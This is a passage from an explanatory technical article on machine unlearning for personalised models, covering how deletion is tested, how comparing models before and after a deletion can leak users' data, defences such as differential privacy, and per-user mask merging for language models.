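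Better tests therefore compare the unlearned model with several retrained models, record by record and layer by layer. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that a model may nearly match a retrained one in accuracy and still treat particular deleted records differently. For recommenders, *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) also measures how far the recommendations for remaining users move from those of a retrained model after 12 to 14 users delete their interactions with a sensitive category. These tests require several full retrainings, so a provider could run them occasionally to check a method, but not for every deletion request.

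### What a deletion reveals

Even if a provider removes Anna's influence perfectly, the removal may expose her in another way. Suppose someone saved the film's number before and after she left, and it rose from 1.57 to 2.33. They can tell that the person who left had rated the film lower than the system predicted. If they also know Anna's number, 2, and the remaining curvature, 3, they can calculate her rating. The change times the curvature is 0.76 × 3 = 2.28. This must equal 2 × (3.14 − her rating), where 3.14 is the rating the system predicted, so she gave the film a 2. Without the deletion, they would have had only the 1.57.

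Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this leak on regression models fitted to image features, with exact deletion. An attacker who saw only the new model did no better than chance, just as with a retrained model. An attacker who saw both the old and new models reached an AUC of 0.9998 after one record was deleted and 0.953 after 250 were deleted together. Across several datasets, the attack identified 11% to 36% of the records in such batches at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers deliberately overfit the models, so a typical shared component might leak less.

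Deleting one person's data can also expose the people who remain. In the film example, Ben's rating moves the film's number by 0.40 while Anna is in the data and by 0.83 after she leaves. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and also found that attacks identified the remaining training data more accurately after a deletion. An attack that used the models from both before and after the deletion did up to 12% better than one that used a single model. The attacker can be the person who asks for the deletion. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), a user has their own data removed, queries the model before and after, and uses the difference to work out whose data is still there.

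Several defences are possible:

- **Deleting in batches** mixes several people's effects. The drop from 0.9998 to 0.953 suggests that this helps only a little when the attacker has a candidate record to test.
- **Showing less output** gives the attacker less to compare. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues' models returned only labels without scores, the attack fell to near chance on one set of images but not on another. A recommender could likewise return a list without predicted ratings.
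- **Adding noise** is the only one of these with a general guarantee. If the provider trains the shared part with user-level differential privacy and retrains it from scratch with fresh noise, the new version doesn't depend on Anna's data at all. Comparing the two versions can then reveal no more about what her data contained than the old version's ε allows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend noise but did not test it.

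Differential privacy also reduces the need for removal, because at a small user-level ε the shared parameters barely reflect Anna's data. But ε adds up across departing users as it does across records, so at ε = 1 per user, eight people leaving together would have a combined ε of 8, a guarantee too weak to count as forgetting them.

### Adapters, merged models and hypernetworks

For language models, exact removal is possible when the provider trains on each user separately and then adds up the weight changes. Kuo and colleagues fine-tune a copy of a pretrained model on each person's data and add all the changes to the original. To remove Anna's influence, the provider subtracts her changes. This works only because nobody else's training depended on hers. If the provider had merged her changes first and then trained Ben's adapter on the merged model, subtracting her changes would not undo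 her effect on Ben's adapter.

Merging hundreds of models in this way ruins their accuracy, because different users' changes interfere. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, gives each user a mask that selects the relevant weights:

1. Before any training, the provider randomly assigns each weight a sign, such as (+, −, +, +) for four weights.
2. During training on one user's data, a weight may change only in the direction of its sign. Otherwise the change stays at zero.
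3. The user's mask records which weights changed.
4. To serve that user, the system applies the merged changes only where the mask allows.

Suppose Ben's changes are (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0) and Anna's are (0, −0.3, 0.3, 0). The merged changes are (0.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0), and Ben's mask selects the first and third, giving (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0). The third value includes 0.3 from Anna. When she leaves, the provider subtracts her changes and discards her mask, and Ben's masked changes become (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0). Earlier methods computed the masks by comparing each user's model with the merged one, so removing Anna would require recomputing every other user's mask.

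Kuo and colleagues tested this with up to 2,500 models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters. On questions about 200 invented authors, the masked models gave the right answers a probability of 99%, while plain merging was no better than the base model. With 500 users, removing one takes 20 training steps, compared with 9,980 for methods that must recompute the masks. Removing all 500 one by one takes about 250 times less computation than retraining a single shared model after each departure. On questions from Stack Overflow, though, the method was less accurate than one model trained on everyone's data, because what the model learned from one user also helped with others.

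The method has two privacy drawbacks. To save space, Kuo and colleagues recompute each user's changes on request instead of storing them. This requires the same random seed, software and hardware, and the user's original data, so the provider must keep Anna's messages to be able to remove their influence later. Each user's mask is also large. It takes one bit per weight, or about 190 megabytes for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far more than the private adapters described earlier. Kuo and colleagues also tried LoRA, which made each user's part much smaller but slightly reduced accuracy.

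Approximate methods for language models are harder to trust. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to make a language model forget selected texts. The team trained two LoRA adapters, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and merged them. In local tests, a membership attack had an AUC of 0.022 on the first, 0.818 on the second and 0.501 on the merged model, which looks like perfect forgetting. An AUC of 0.022 is as bad for privacy as 0.978, because an attacker can reverse the answers. Merging balanced the two errors only on the data the team had tested. On the competition's evaluation, the merged model scored 0.048 for resistance to the attack, where 1 is best, compared with 0.997 locally.

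Many other papers on unlearning with LoRA cover methods that train an adapter to suppress something in the base model, such as harmful knowledge. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) reviews these methods. They don't remove one user's influence from an adapter, and like *Obliviate*'s correction, the suppression may disappear if the adapter is removed.

Hypernetworks and shared adapters trained on many users together are the hardest case. Each training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced, so the provider can't separate out Anna's contribution and subtract it. Sharding would require several hypernetworks, each trained on fewer people, but a hypernetwork needs a large and varied population to work for newcomers. An influence function would require estimating the curvature of a large neural network, where the formula's assumptions hold only approximately.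 The experiments above don't cover either option on hypernetworks, so full retraining and user-level differential privacy are the safer choices. Even after retraining, the adapters that the old hypernetwork generated for Ben and Carla would still reflect Anna's history, so the provider would have to regenerate them.
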